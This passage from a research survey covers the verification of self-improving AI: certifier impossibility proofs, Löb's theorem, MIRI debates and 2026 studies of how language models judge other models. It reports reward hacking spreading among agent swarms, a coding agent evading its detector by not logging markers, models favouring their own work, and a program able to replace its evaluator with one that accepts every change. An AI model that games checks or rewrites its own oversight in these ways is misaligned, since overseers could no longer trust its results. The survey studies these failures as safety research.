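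Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a rule called Two-Gate, which has two conditions. A new version must beat the old one on separate validation data by a margin that allows for sampling error. It must also belong to a family of limited VC dimension, which the designers choose before they look at that data. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least some fixed amount. Unlike the error budget, this rule can reuse the same validation data, because the allowance for sampling error covers the entire family at once.

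The rule also limits how many times the agent can improve. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30%, the best rule in the family has an error rate of 10%, and each accepted change must truly reduce the error rate by at least 2 percentage points, at most ten changes can pass. To go further, the designers would have to enlarge the family, which would require more data.

An agent might also raise its utility by loosening the rule. Wang and colleagues therefore require either that the rule never change or that every change to it preserve the limit on flexibility. They acknowledge that this leads to a regress, because whatever protects the rule must also be protected, and they do not claim to have fully solved it. Their paper has no experiments, and they note that a usable limit would require a reliable way to calculate a real agent's flexibility, which may be hard when several parts change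 at once.

### Old test results under new rules

A test can also stop being a good guide because the world changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with small programs that have to check for permission before actions such as writing a file or using a tool on someone's behalf. Each program started out correct, and language models then repeatedly rewrote it to make it cheaper to run. A separate record showed whether later versions did anything without permission and whether they completed the work they were allowed to do, so a program could not pass by refusing everything.

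One way to save money is to remember that a user has permission and check again only when the version number on the user's access token changes. A program that did this passed all the initial tests. Then the service began to allow delegated permission, which depends on another person's permission. If that person loses permission, the version number on the user's token doesn't change, so the cheaper program continues without authorisation.

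In 72 runs, the researchers made changes like this after four generations of rewriting. GPT-5.6 Sol had written the current program in 24 of those runs, and 22 of its programs were unsafe under the new rules, although they had passed every earlier test. Programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss work they were allowed to do, while those by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The original programs, which checked for permission every time, still worked in all 72 runs.

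A proof might have made this failure easier to anticipate, though it would not have prevented it. Proving that the more efficient program was safe would have required the premise that permission never changes without a new version number. Anyone who introduced delegated permission could then have looked for programs that relied on this premise, which a list of passed tests would not include.

The language models soon repaired the unsafe programs when they kept editing them. Whether the system then used the repaired version depended on how it chose from its archive. In 48 further runs, the researchers used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's code to select parents and update the archive. When the system relied on stored test scores, it kept the same unsafe program in 22 runs, even after 100 edits, although each of those archives contained a correct program. When it retested the archive under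 the new rules, in every run it chose a program that passed all the tests. Six of these programs still acted without permission when the researchers tried new combinations of events.

Retesting the program about to run was important. Retesting only the programs chosen for further editing left 22 of the original 72 runs with an unsafe program in use, the same number as with no retesting.

A system also needs a plan for when the current program and all its proposed replacements fail. If it rejects the replacements and keeps the current program, it may keep running code it has already found to be unsafe. This happened in 14 cases where GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tried to repair a failed program and neither of its two proposals passed. Going back to the original program restored safety in all 14. The original was also a better starting point for repairs. In a comparison that began with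 the same 42 failed programs, six generations of editing the failed code left 14 unsafe, while editing the original left one, though the benefit varied between language models.

Programs still improved under these precautions. In the main experiment, which covered four kinds of task and 12 generations, the runs that fully tested every candidate all ended with correct programs, and running costs fell by more than 43% on average. This figure excludes the cost of the tests, which can exceed the savings if each version is used only briefly.

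The system had a lot of help in the experiments. People supplied a correct first program, announced the new rules and provided tests for them, and the language models that did the rewriting never changed. An agent without a trusted original has to fall back on an earlier version that passes the current tests, or stop until it has a version that does.

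## A 2026 proof that no procedure can certify every self-improvement

Löb's theorem does not stop an agent that accepts changes by testing them, but self-reference can still make the test fail. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no program can always give an answer, accept every improvement and reject everything else. They checked their three main theorems in Lean.

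### Agents, improvements and certifiers

An agent in this model is any program, such as a trained network together with the code that runs it. A program is a finite string of symbols, so it can have a code number, as formulas do in Gödel's scheme. A program p may run forever on some inputs, and the function it computes has no value for those inputs.

Each program has a true score, J. In the simplest version, J(p) is 1 if p stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A program q is a strict improvement on p if J(q) > J(p). No program can calculate J in every case, because Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

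A certifier, V, takes the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and either accepts or rejects q. It could be a set of tests or an automated reviewer, but it must be a program that always stops with an answer. It is sound if it accepts only strict improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. By Theorem 1, no certifier is both sound and complete.

### A program that uses its own description

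The proof needs a program that runs the certifier on its own code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that such a program can exist, although it would seem to need a full copy of its code inside that same code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions*, Kleene proved the theorem "with little explanation" in a 1938 paper on notations for infinite ordinals.

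Let f be any computable procedure that turns each program into some program. The theorem is that there is a program e that computes the same function as f(e). Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, include a short proof:

1. For any program u, let d(u) be a program that first runs u on u's own code, then treats the result as a program and runs that on whatever input d(u) received.
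2. Writing out d(u) is a mechanical matter of editing text. So there is a program v that takes any u and outputs f(d(u)).
3. Let e be d(v). When e runs, it first runs v on v's own code, which gives f(d(v)), and then runs that program.
4. Since d(v) is e, running e has the same effect as running f(e).

A programmer can therefore write "take my own code" as a step in any program. The diagonal lemma does the same job for sentences.

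### A modification that defeats the certifier

Let p be a program that outputs 0, and let V be any certifier. The recursion theorem provides a program q that computes V(p, q) and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so V is unsound.
- If V rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is a strict improvement, so V is incomplete.

Because V always stops, q does too. The argument also works for other scores, such as average reward in a simulated environment, as long as the score depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and at least two programs score differently. The defeating candidate then behaves like the lower-scoring program if V accepts the candidate and like the higher-scoring one if V rejects it.

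Henry Rice proved a more general result, now called Rice's theorem, in 1953. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) contrasts such properties with properties of the code itself, such as having at most 100 internal states, which an algorithm can check.

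Once p is fixed, "better than p" is a property of the kind Rice's theorem covers. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is therefore close to a restatement of it. Their explicit construction also works for a task that looks easier, which is to find one improvement in a list instead of judging every candidate. A searcher receives p and the code of a program that lists proposals, and either returns one of the proposals or reports that it found none. Theorem 2 is that no searcher that always stops can meet both of these conditions for every list:

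- Whatever it returns is a strict improvement.
- If the list contains a strict improvement, it returns something.

The list that defeats a given searcher contains one new program, q, followed by endless copies of p. When q runs, it runs the searcher on this same list, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 otherwise. So q is worthless if the searcher picks it and an improvement if the searcher doesn't. In the second case, the searcher has missed the only improvement on the list, because every other proposal is a copy of p.

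### Certifiers that err, abstain or use statistics

Allowing occasional mistakes does not help if the limit on mistakes applies to every pair of programs. Suppose a certifier flips coins, accepts each strict improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts anything else with probability at most 1/3. If it always stops however the coins land, another program can go through every possible sequence of flips and accept q when the certifier's probability of accepting it is above 1/2. That program would be sound and complete, which Theorem 1 rules out.

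Keeping the certifier's code secret makes the defeating candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. A certifier that changes as it learns has a different defeating candidate in each state. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because Moser and colleagues do not treat a person's judgement as a computable procedure.

A certifier can be sound if it may answer "don't know". But if the agent keeps the old program after that answer, the effect is the same as a rejection, so the agent misses at least one improvement. The proof-based gate of a Gödel machine is such a certifier. Moser and colleagues show that, if its proof system is sound, it misses infinitely many improvements. A computer could try every proof and list all the pairs that the gate would accept, but no computer can list exactly the pairs in which q is better than p. If the gate missed only finitely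 many of those pairs, a computer could list exactly those pairs by adding the missed ones to the first list.

Gödel's second theorem gives an example of a missed improvement. Let p search for a contradiction in PA and output 1 if it finds one, and let q output 1 immediately. Since PA is consistent, p searches forever and scores 0, so q is better. Proving this in PA would require proving that p never finds a contradiction, which PA cannot do. A gate that requires a proof in PA therefore rejects q.

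With this simple score, every missed improvement involves a current program that runs forever. If p plainly outputs 0, a record of q stopping with output 1 is enough to prove that q is better. Even a candidate that outputs 1 only because the gate rejected it can be resubmitted with that record. The loss from requiring proof may therefore be smaller than "infinitely many" suggests.

The error budget for statistical tests also escapes the result about coin flips, because it does not promise to accept every improvement.

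Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, finds a statistical limit that does not involve self-reference. A classifier uses some features of each proposed change to classify it as safe or unsafe. Safe and unsafe changes overlap in these features, so a stricter threshold blocks more of both. The total risk stays finite if the chance of accepting an unsafe change at step n falls in proportion to 1/n², or to any power of 1/n above the first. But under a condition on the overlap, the expected number of safe changes the classifier ever accepts is then finite too.

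The limit is severe even over a finite period. Suppose the average safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation, and we allow at most one expected mistake over a million steps. The best classifier then accepts about 87 safe changes, while a verifier that proves half of the safe changes safe accepts about 500,000. Scrivens also tested a verifier on the small language model GPT-2. It accepted 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, though its guarantee relied on estimates of how sharply the model's behaviour could change.

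Scrivens's theorem does not cover some schedules on which the risk falls more slowly. It also assumes that the evidence about each change does not keep getting better. The error-budget rule avoids the limit by collecting more trials for each successive version, which makes good and bad versions easier to tell apart.

Moser and colleagues call the gap between certifiers and true improvement structural rather than statistical. Developers can often reduce reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what they wanted, by measuring something closer to their goal. Better measurement cannot close the gap in Theorem 1, because the theorem applies even when the certifier is built around exactly the right goal.

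That is correct, but Moser and colleagues are less convincing when they also present the candidate that defeats the certifier as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking. The coding agent that fooled its detector by no longer logging markers did not need self-reference. The candidate in the theorem is a good program whenever the certifier rejects it. Few developers will ever receive such a candidate unless somebody sets out to defeat their certifier.

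### What a time limit restores

The impossibility no longer holds when the score has a time limit. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Theorem 3 describes a searcher that looks at the first B proposals on a list, allows a fixed time for generating each one, runs each for T steps, and returns the first that scores higher than p. This searcher always stops, and anything it returns is an improvement under J_T. If all B proposals are generated in time and at least one is an improvement, it finds one.

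The earlier trick fails because the defeating candidate must run the searcher before answering. The searcher takes more than T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can also vary from case to case, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance. Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents acting in a simulated environment, provided there are finitely many actions, observations and steps, and all probabilities and rewards are exact fractions.

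Coding agents that run a fixed benchmark with time limits roughly meet these conditions. But the guarantee covers only the limited score, and repeated updates can raise that score while lowering the true one. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but always takes slightly too long, so its limited score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After five updates, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so both scores are 5. Every update passed a sound and complete test of the limited score. Moser and colleagues suggest retesting periodically with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

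### How this differs from Löb's theorem

Both theorems depend on self-reference, but their assumptions differ. Löb's theorem applies to a theory that can describe its own proofs. The theory may leave some questions undecided, and a search through its proofs may never end. A certifier needs no information about itself, but it must always halt with an answer.

The two theorems also rule out different things. The certifier theorem shows that no certifier can judge all programs correctly. No single program is misjudged by every certifier, because a designer can build any finite number of correct answers into one. Löb's theorem stops a consistent theory from proving its own soundness schema, so the Löbian obstacle arises even when the successor is an exact copy of the parent.

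Neither result follows directly from the other, and removing one obstacle can leave the other in place. In the example with two registers, multiplication shows whether any given pair is right, but a parent that uses PA still cannot prove that a successor acting on PA-proofs will never write a wrong pair. A parent that uses PA⁺ can trust a successor that uses PA, but some questions about which programs are better still cannot be settled in PA⁺.

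Undecidability gives a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. If a sound theory with machine-checkable proofs settled every question of the form "is q better than p?", a program could search those proofs until it found the answer, and it would be a sound and complete certifier. No such certifier exists, so every such theory leaves some of these questions open. Showing that the theory cannot prove its own reliability requires Gödel's second theorem or Löb's theorem.

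Zhang and colleagues also treat these as two separate obstacles. Their self-improving program avoids Rice's theorem by testing itself for only a limited number of steps, and it avoids Löb's theorem by requiring only approximate trust in its successor over the same period.

### Staying within programs one understands

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) stress in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, and a designer doesn't need to judge every possible program. A designer can start with a finite set of components, and ways of combining them, that are proven to keep a system safe. These allow infinitely many combinations, all safe by construction.

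Melo and colleagues also propose a filter that checks each output of an AI model and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default, much like the proof checker that reviews a proposer's output before it can affect the world. The model has to stop before the filter can check its answer. Language models usually have a limit on output length, but an agent that calls one in a loop may never stop, and a filter that judges one output at a time may miss the combined effect of many. They therefore want a guarantee that the whole system will reach a final state within a reasonable time.

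The reply is strong in the case of self-improvement, because a parent can choose its successor rather than receive a random program. It can reject any design it does not know how to analyse.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite machines that stop does not solve the problem. An algorithm can in principle check one such machine, but no algorithm can check whether a safety condition holds for all finite machines, and a self-modifying system might become any of them. Gumbau Mezquita then applies Rice's theorem to self-modification and concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour stops changing.

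That conclusion does not follow, because the theorem about self-modification assumes a rule for making changes that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A rule that only combines proven components never does this, and the designer can prove it once for all future versions, even if their behaviour keeps changing. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one carefully chosen sequence of programs.

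The designer must supply the understanding, however. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) considers an agent that learns a rule from a teacher and wants to know when it can safely do without the teacher. Suppose the agent has a list of N candidate rules and a finite set of test questions, and any two candidates that agree on the test questions agree on everything. The agent needs at most N − 1 answers to be certain of the rule. But no general procedure can work out suitable test questions from the candidates' code, even when there are only two candidates. For example, one candidate might answer "no" to every number, while the other answers "yes" to a number t if some long computation stops within t steps. With a valid set of test questions, one could determine whether the computation ever stops.

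Lu assumes that the teacher never makes a mistake and that the right rule is on the list. Neither is safe to assume about ordinary training. An agent that can tolerate some errors needs much less evidence before it dismisses the teacher. In an experiment where 99% of the inputs came from a narrow range, a statistical rule that aimed for at most 2% error dismissed the teacher in about 91% of runs, and its error never exceeded 2%. A rule that waited until the inputs it had seen made every answer certain dismissed the teacher in only about 5% of runs.

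Zhang and colleagues raise a different worry about restrictions: a program that can rewrite all of its own code can also rewrite any safety rule written there. Their proof lets the program replace its evaluator with one that accepts every change, so it shows what the program could become but doesn't show that a program with a working evaluator would ever approve those steps. They also assume that the program has full access to its own code, and they find no evidence that current language models have such access. They conjecture that a system needs a threshold level of self-knowledge for sustained self-improvement.

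Restricting the class of programs gets around Rice's theorem, but it does not fully get around Löb's. A parent can approve endless improvements within a class it already understands. A much more capable successor will probably try designs that the parent has never considered, so the parent has to decide in advance whether to allow them. If the parent allows them because the successor will adopt only designs it has proved safe, the parent is again assuming that whatever its successor proves is true.

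## Whether reasoners that do not rely on proof escape, and how language models judge other models

People rely on colleagues and on their own future selves without proving that they will reason correctly. Language models do not reason from a fixed set of axioms either. Critics have argued since 2013 that the Löbian obstacle therefore has little to do with real AI. Researchers at MIRI accepted part of this argument but disagreed about how much confidence a self-modifying system needs.

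### People and ordinary programs

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, argued in the 2013 forum post *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* that theoretical ideas often arrive decades later than they could have, and gave the reflection principle for probabilities as one example. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning graduate student at Stanford, replied that MIRI had oversold this result. The case for it assumed that Löb's theorem would cause trouble for AI. Steinhardt doubted this because people can predict their own future behaviour, and he had seen no argument that AI should be different. He also pointed out that programmers prove facts about programs all the time, although no method works for every program.

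A commenter who knew programming language theory objected to the point about programs, noting that undecidability comes up constantly in that field and that researchers deal with it by designing languages and methods in which it cannot arise. The correction is fair, but it hardly weakens Steinhardt's case, since an AI could restrict itself to such languages and methods.

Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of the reflection principle, but thought Steinhardt had missed the point. He argued that people can do something without anyone understanding how it works, and that no formal framework yet captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He did not insist on proof, and would have been happy with any account of how such a belief could be justified. Steinhardt answered that human reasoning seems so far from running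 into Gödel's or Löb's theorem that the theorems are an odd place to start.

He also sketched a more practical approach. Suppose a program is going to replace the routine that chooses its actions, and must show that the new routine will eventually do better than the old one and keep doing better. Probably no method can settle this for every possible routine, but the program can choose a routine that is easy to analyse. For example, it can sort all possible states of the world into finitely many groups, and draw an arrow from one group to another whenever some state in the first could lead to some state in the second. The resulting map includes every sequence of events that can happen, and some that can't. If no path on the map leads to a bad group, no real sequence of events does either, and a computer can check every path.

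Fallenstein thought this would work only for programs whose behaviour the parent can follow in detail. If each version of a self-improving AI writes the next, the millionth might use designs that the first could not understand. The first would have to argue that the millionth is safe because the 999,999th builds only safe successors, that the 999,999th does so because the 999,998th built it, and so on. Each step assumes that one version reasons correctly about the next.

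Steinhardt had also suggested requiring a safety proof for every modification. Fallenstein pointed out that MIRI's work had started from this rule. Steinhardt considered the rule safe because he assumed that a change with a safety proof is safe. By Löb's theorem, the AI cannot make the same assumption about its own proofs.

Another participant offered a test case in which a robot arm bakes cakes in a box that also contains a red button that kills a puppy when pressed. A flawless safety module vetoes any action that has a real chance of pressing the button. The cakes are poor, so the designers let the AI rewrite any of its code, including the safety module, as long as the module approves. The participant asked whether the module would approve replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one.

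The module should probably approve the new sorting routine. It can prove that both routines sort every list in the same way, so the new program will make the same choices as the old one, only faster. This is enough if the module only has to show that the change is no worse than leaving the code alone. It is not enough under the 2013 rule, because that parent needs a proof that its successor is safe, and it lacks one even for an exact copy of itself. The more relaxed standard therefore permits a lot of ordinary maintenance. But it does not cover a new safety module that is supposed to have better judgement than the old one, because the two will sometimes disagree and the old one has to decide in advance whether to defer.

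### A billion rewrites

Fallenstein replied to the point about people that nobody has ever modified themselves on the scale that a self-improving AI might. Suppose someone copies Steinhardt's brain into a computer, and the copy tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected the copy either to fail or to work out how much confidence each change required and stop long before the billionth. Fallenstein knew of no way to get enough confidence other than formally verified proofs, but would have taken the Löbian obstacle less seriously if shown a convincing case that the copy could succeed by ordinary careful thought.

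When Fallenstein asked, Steinhardt agreed that he roughly believed some other kind of reasoning, closer to human thought than to logic, would probably be safe enough. He was not claiming that human reasoning itself is good enough. Fallenstein thought a safe alternative of this kind was possible but not very likely, and wondered how anyone would find it.

Muehlhauser (2013), in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, had already discussed with Fallenstein how small the risk in each rewrite should be. If each rewrite has less than a one in 100 billion chance of going wrong, that is enough to give an AI a 99% chance of keeping its goals through a billion rewrites. Muehlhauser mentioned that Steinhardt would rather use a martingale, a random quantity whose average next value equals its present value.

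For example, suppose designers can give each version of an AI a danger score. The score is never negative, it reaches 1 and stays there if there is a disaster, and on average no rewrite increases it. If the first version scores 0.01, the chance of a disaster is at most 1%, however many rewrites follow. This is because the average score over all possible histories never exceeds 0.01. If more than 1% of those histories ended in disaster, their scores alone would push the average above 0.01. A single rewrite can then carry a risk much larger than one in 100 billion, as long as the score falls enough when nothing goes wrong to keep the average from rising.

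Fallenstein accepted martingales as a more flexible way to decide how much risk to allow at each step, but not as a substitute for proof. Someone still has to show that rewrites do not increase the score on average, even when a later, much more capable version of the AI chooses them. Experiments cannot establish this in advance, because nobody can repeatedly test whether an early rewrite still has the intended results after the AI has spread through the solar system.

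Muehlhauser and Fallenstein also doubted that people's experience of changing their minds is a good guide. Muehlhauser had gone from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, which greatly changed how he weighed evidence, but as far as anyone knows his brain kept using the same basic learning algorithms.

Fallenstein's argument depends heavily on the number of rewrites. AI companies now replace their leading models every few months. Ten replacements, each with a one in a thousand chance of disaster, carry a total risk of about 1%, and developers can study each one before they release it. Training adjusts a model's parameters an enormous number of times, and one critic of MIRI remarked that nearly all learning is self-modification in this sense. But the model does not have to approve those adjustments, and people can test the result. Each step would again require extreme confidence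 if AI systems began to redesign one another faster than people could check.

Muehlhauser doubted that formal verification could scale to a whole AI, because it takes so much human labour. Fallenstein replied that future AIs would not get tired of turning their intuitions into long chains of boring lemmas, and the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports this prediction. But Fallenstein also expected an AI to prove theorems about all of its own parts. When Claude helped to verify the Lean checker con-leche, it proved something about a program with precise rules, which is much easier than proving anything useful about Claude itself.

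### Whether a good record carries over

In October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three people who doubted MIRI's strategy: Steinhardt, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky told them that the Löbian obstacle would probably turn out to be irrelevant to AI. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and he hoped the work would teach them something about self-reference in general. Steinhardt had heard him call it "not a big obstacle" several times, and had always thought he meant a small obstacle.

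They disagreed more about what a good track record can show. Yudkowsky trusted statistics for repeated draws from the same barrel. If 1,000 draws had gone well, he would trust the next to have less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing. Such figures assume that if exactly one of 1,001 draws fails, it is no more likely to be the last than any other, so the chance of 1,000 successes followed by a failure is at most one in 1,001. That assumption no longer holds if something changes just before the last draw. Yudkowsky thought becoming superintelligent would be such a change, and so would moving from simulations to the real world.

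He imagined an AI that has learned to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by making people happy, and it passes 10,000 checks. Once it becomes more powerful, it covers everything in smiley faces instead. Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausible, because such a crude goal seemed strange in a system that would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile at all. Steinhardt added that the world changes constantly, and a system that could not cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent.

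Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example understands the difference between happiness and a smiley face, and that the programmers have misunderstood what it is trying to do. An AI can notice and correct false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but wrong goals don't make its predictions fail. Amodei suggested that many dangerous AIs might make obvious mistakes first, since being safe and working properly are connected. Yudkowsky thought that an AI has to work properly to be safe, but that an unsafe AI can work properly too.

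Experiments with self-improving programs support Yudkowsky's narrower point about changed conditions. The programs that cached permissions passed every early test but became unsafe when the rules changed. The experiments also support Steinhardt and Amodei to some extent, because the failures were visible and language models could repair them once people supplied new tests.

Some members of the group supported using proof for some parts of the problem and other methods, such as testing, for the rest. Yudkowsky called first-order logic, the kind used in PA, a poor fit for the outside world, and wanted proofs about an AI's reasoning, not about its environment. He was fairly comfortable with a learned vision system in a safe AI, since it would only supply beliefs, but much more nervous about learned components that directly controlled changes to the AI's own code. Muehlhauser compared the task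 to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove things about others and add backup hardware.

Karnofsky thought MIRI was trying to solve these problems too early. He expected researchers to have much better tools once they had a working AI to experiment on, and he thought they would need those tools to have any real chance of solving them. Researchers can now run experiments of this kind.

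### Different ways to escape

The claim that learned systems escape the Löbian obstacle may mean only that Löb's theorem does not apply to them. This is true of today's language models, whose beliefs come nowhere near satisfying the three derivability conditions. Even an ideal reasoner can avoid the theorem by using probabilities, as Armstrong's counterexample showed.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, largely conceded this point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), where he answered the reviewers of Fallenstein and Kumar's work on HOL. He agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic and that a principled probabilistic reasoner probably would not have similar trouble with self-reference. He also noted that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. MIRI used logic because it was the best existing tool for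 describing claims such as "this program outputs 7".

But a system can avoid Löb's theorem and still lack a good reason to trust its successor. Soares argued that heuristics that approximate an unworkable method probably won't work very well either. He added that self-reference causes trouble outside logic too, so anyone designing heuristics that reason about themselves should find out which kinds of self-reference are reliable.

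The first part of this argument seems too strong, because an approximation sometimes works where the exact version fails. The reflection principle for probabilities works because it tolerates tiny errors, and a search for better programs works if the score has a time limit. But every such approach has a drawback. Logical inductors offer guarantees only in the limit, error budgets require more and more evidence, and the agents in Demski's later work must trust choices they have not yet made. So the need for a guarantee does return in another form, at least for anyone who wants assurance about a long line of successors or about untested conditions.

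One reviewer had suggested giving an agent enough extra axioms to trust any chosen finite number of successors. Soares replied that MIRI was not planning to run an agent based on arithmetic, with only a large enough number left to choose. It wanted to use the obstacle as a clue to what is missing from our understanding of good reasoning. He thought the real disagreement with the reviewers was about how hard it would be to make a smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, which does not depend on Löb's theorem.

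A more worrying possibility is that learned systems escape the obstacle only because they trust without good grounds. A proof-based parent doesn't build a successor unless it can justify doing so, whereas a language model can approve one successor after another indefinitely. Its approval is only as good as its judgement, which researchers can measure.

### Choosing between research plans

Several studies from 2026 examine how language models judge or respond to other work. They show how reliable a model's judgement is when it has no proof to go on. They do not test Löb's theorem, because no model in them has to prove anything about a successor or approves its own replacement.

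*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. An AI that helps design its successors would often face this kind of choice, because it has to pick a plan before anyone has seen the results.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions based on real research projects. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which the same researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other and reported strong confidence in both scores.

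Baig and colleagues estimated human performance by comparing these preferences with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The scores agreed with the preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Guessing would give 50%.

Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one would do this well. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by the same amount when it had to score each proposal separately, which would be a surprising coincidence if it were only guessing.

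Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score comes from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Some models did better when Baig and colleagues showed them examples of the researchers' preferences, but they often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

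Newer models have not solved the problem. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Astra, one of the strongest public models, did worse than guessing would, and two other recent models scored close to chance. The advances that made models so much better at mathematics and programming have not obviously helped them here.

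The benchmark measures agreement with a small group of researchers, not whether a proposal would have led to good research. The researchers also found the task hard. They agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, and the 77% applies to pairs chosen because one researcher had a clear and confident preference. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which fits their schedule of 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. The commenter thought that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Both might do better with more time and access to earlier research. For now, a parent that chose its successor's design by asking a language model to compare plans would have little reason to rely on the answer.

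### Judging their own work and copying each other

A parent should be able to recognise when someone else's design is better than its own. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

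This is almost the opposite of the Löbian obstacle, in which a proof-based parent cannot justify building an exact copy of itself. A model with this bias might choose a copy of itself over something better. If each generation judged the next in this way, the line of successors could continue forever without improving and could pass on its faults. Epoch's finding is about pieces of work, though, and a model might judge a whole successor differently, especially if it had test results.

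Epoch also found a large gap between two models that are about equal on its index of benchmark scores. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of Epoch's standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. A parent that chose between them by the index would have missed this difference.

Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and get away with it, and they kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents next to a cheater also cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

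Vaid found that rejecting a cheat did little to stop it from spreading to other agents. An agent that sees a cheat succeed might reasonably conclude that the people in charge don't mind, but that wouldn't explain why rejected cheats also spread. The agents seem to have followed their teammates' behaviour without much regard for whether it was acceptable.

These agents were teammates rather than parents and successors, and copying an agent's behaviour is different from deciding that it is trustworthy. Still, the experiments suggest a problem for any system in which models check one another. Adding reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes, so if a reviewer starts to cheat after seeing the work it is reviewing, a long chain of reviewers may provide much less protection than you would expect from its length.

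### Where automated researchers do well

AI agents have done much better at safety research when they could measure the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

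This is consistent with the poor results on *TASTE*. When a fault can be measured reliably, an agent can propose many methods, test them and keep the best without knowing in advance which will work, and nobody needs to trust its opinion. The measurement serves much the same purpose as a proof checker does for an untrusted proposer, although a good score can mislead in ways that a valid proof cannot.

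Karnofsky's hope for a better laboratory therefore looks justified for faults that people can define and measure. But choosing a successor also raises questions that people can't measure this way, such as whether it will remain safe after it becomes much more capable or starts designing its own successors. Agents cannot answer these questions by trying many options and keeping the best, because nobody can score the options until it is too late to choose. Someone has to judge the plan in advance, and so far language models are not good at that.
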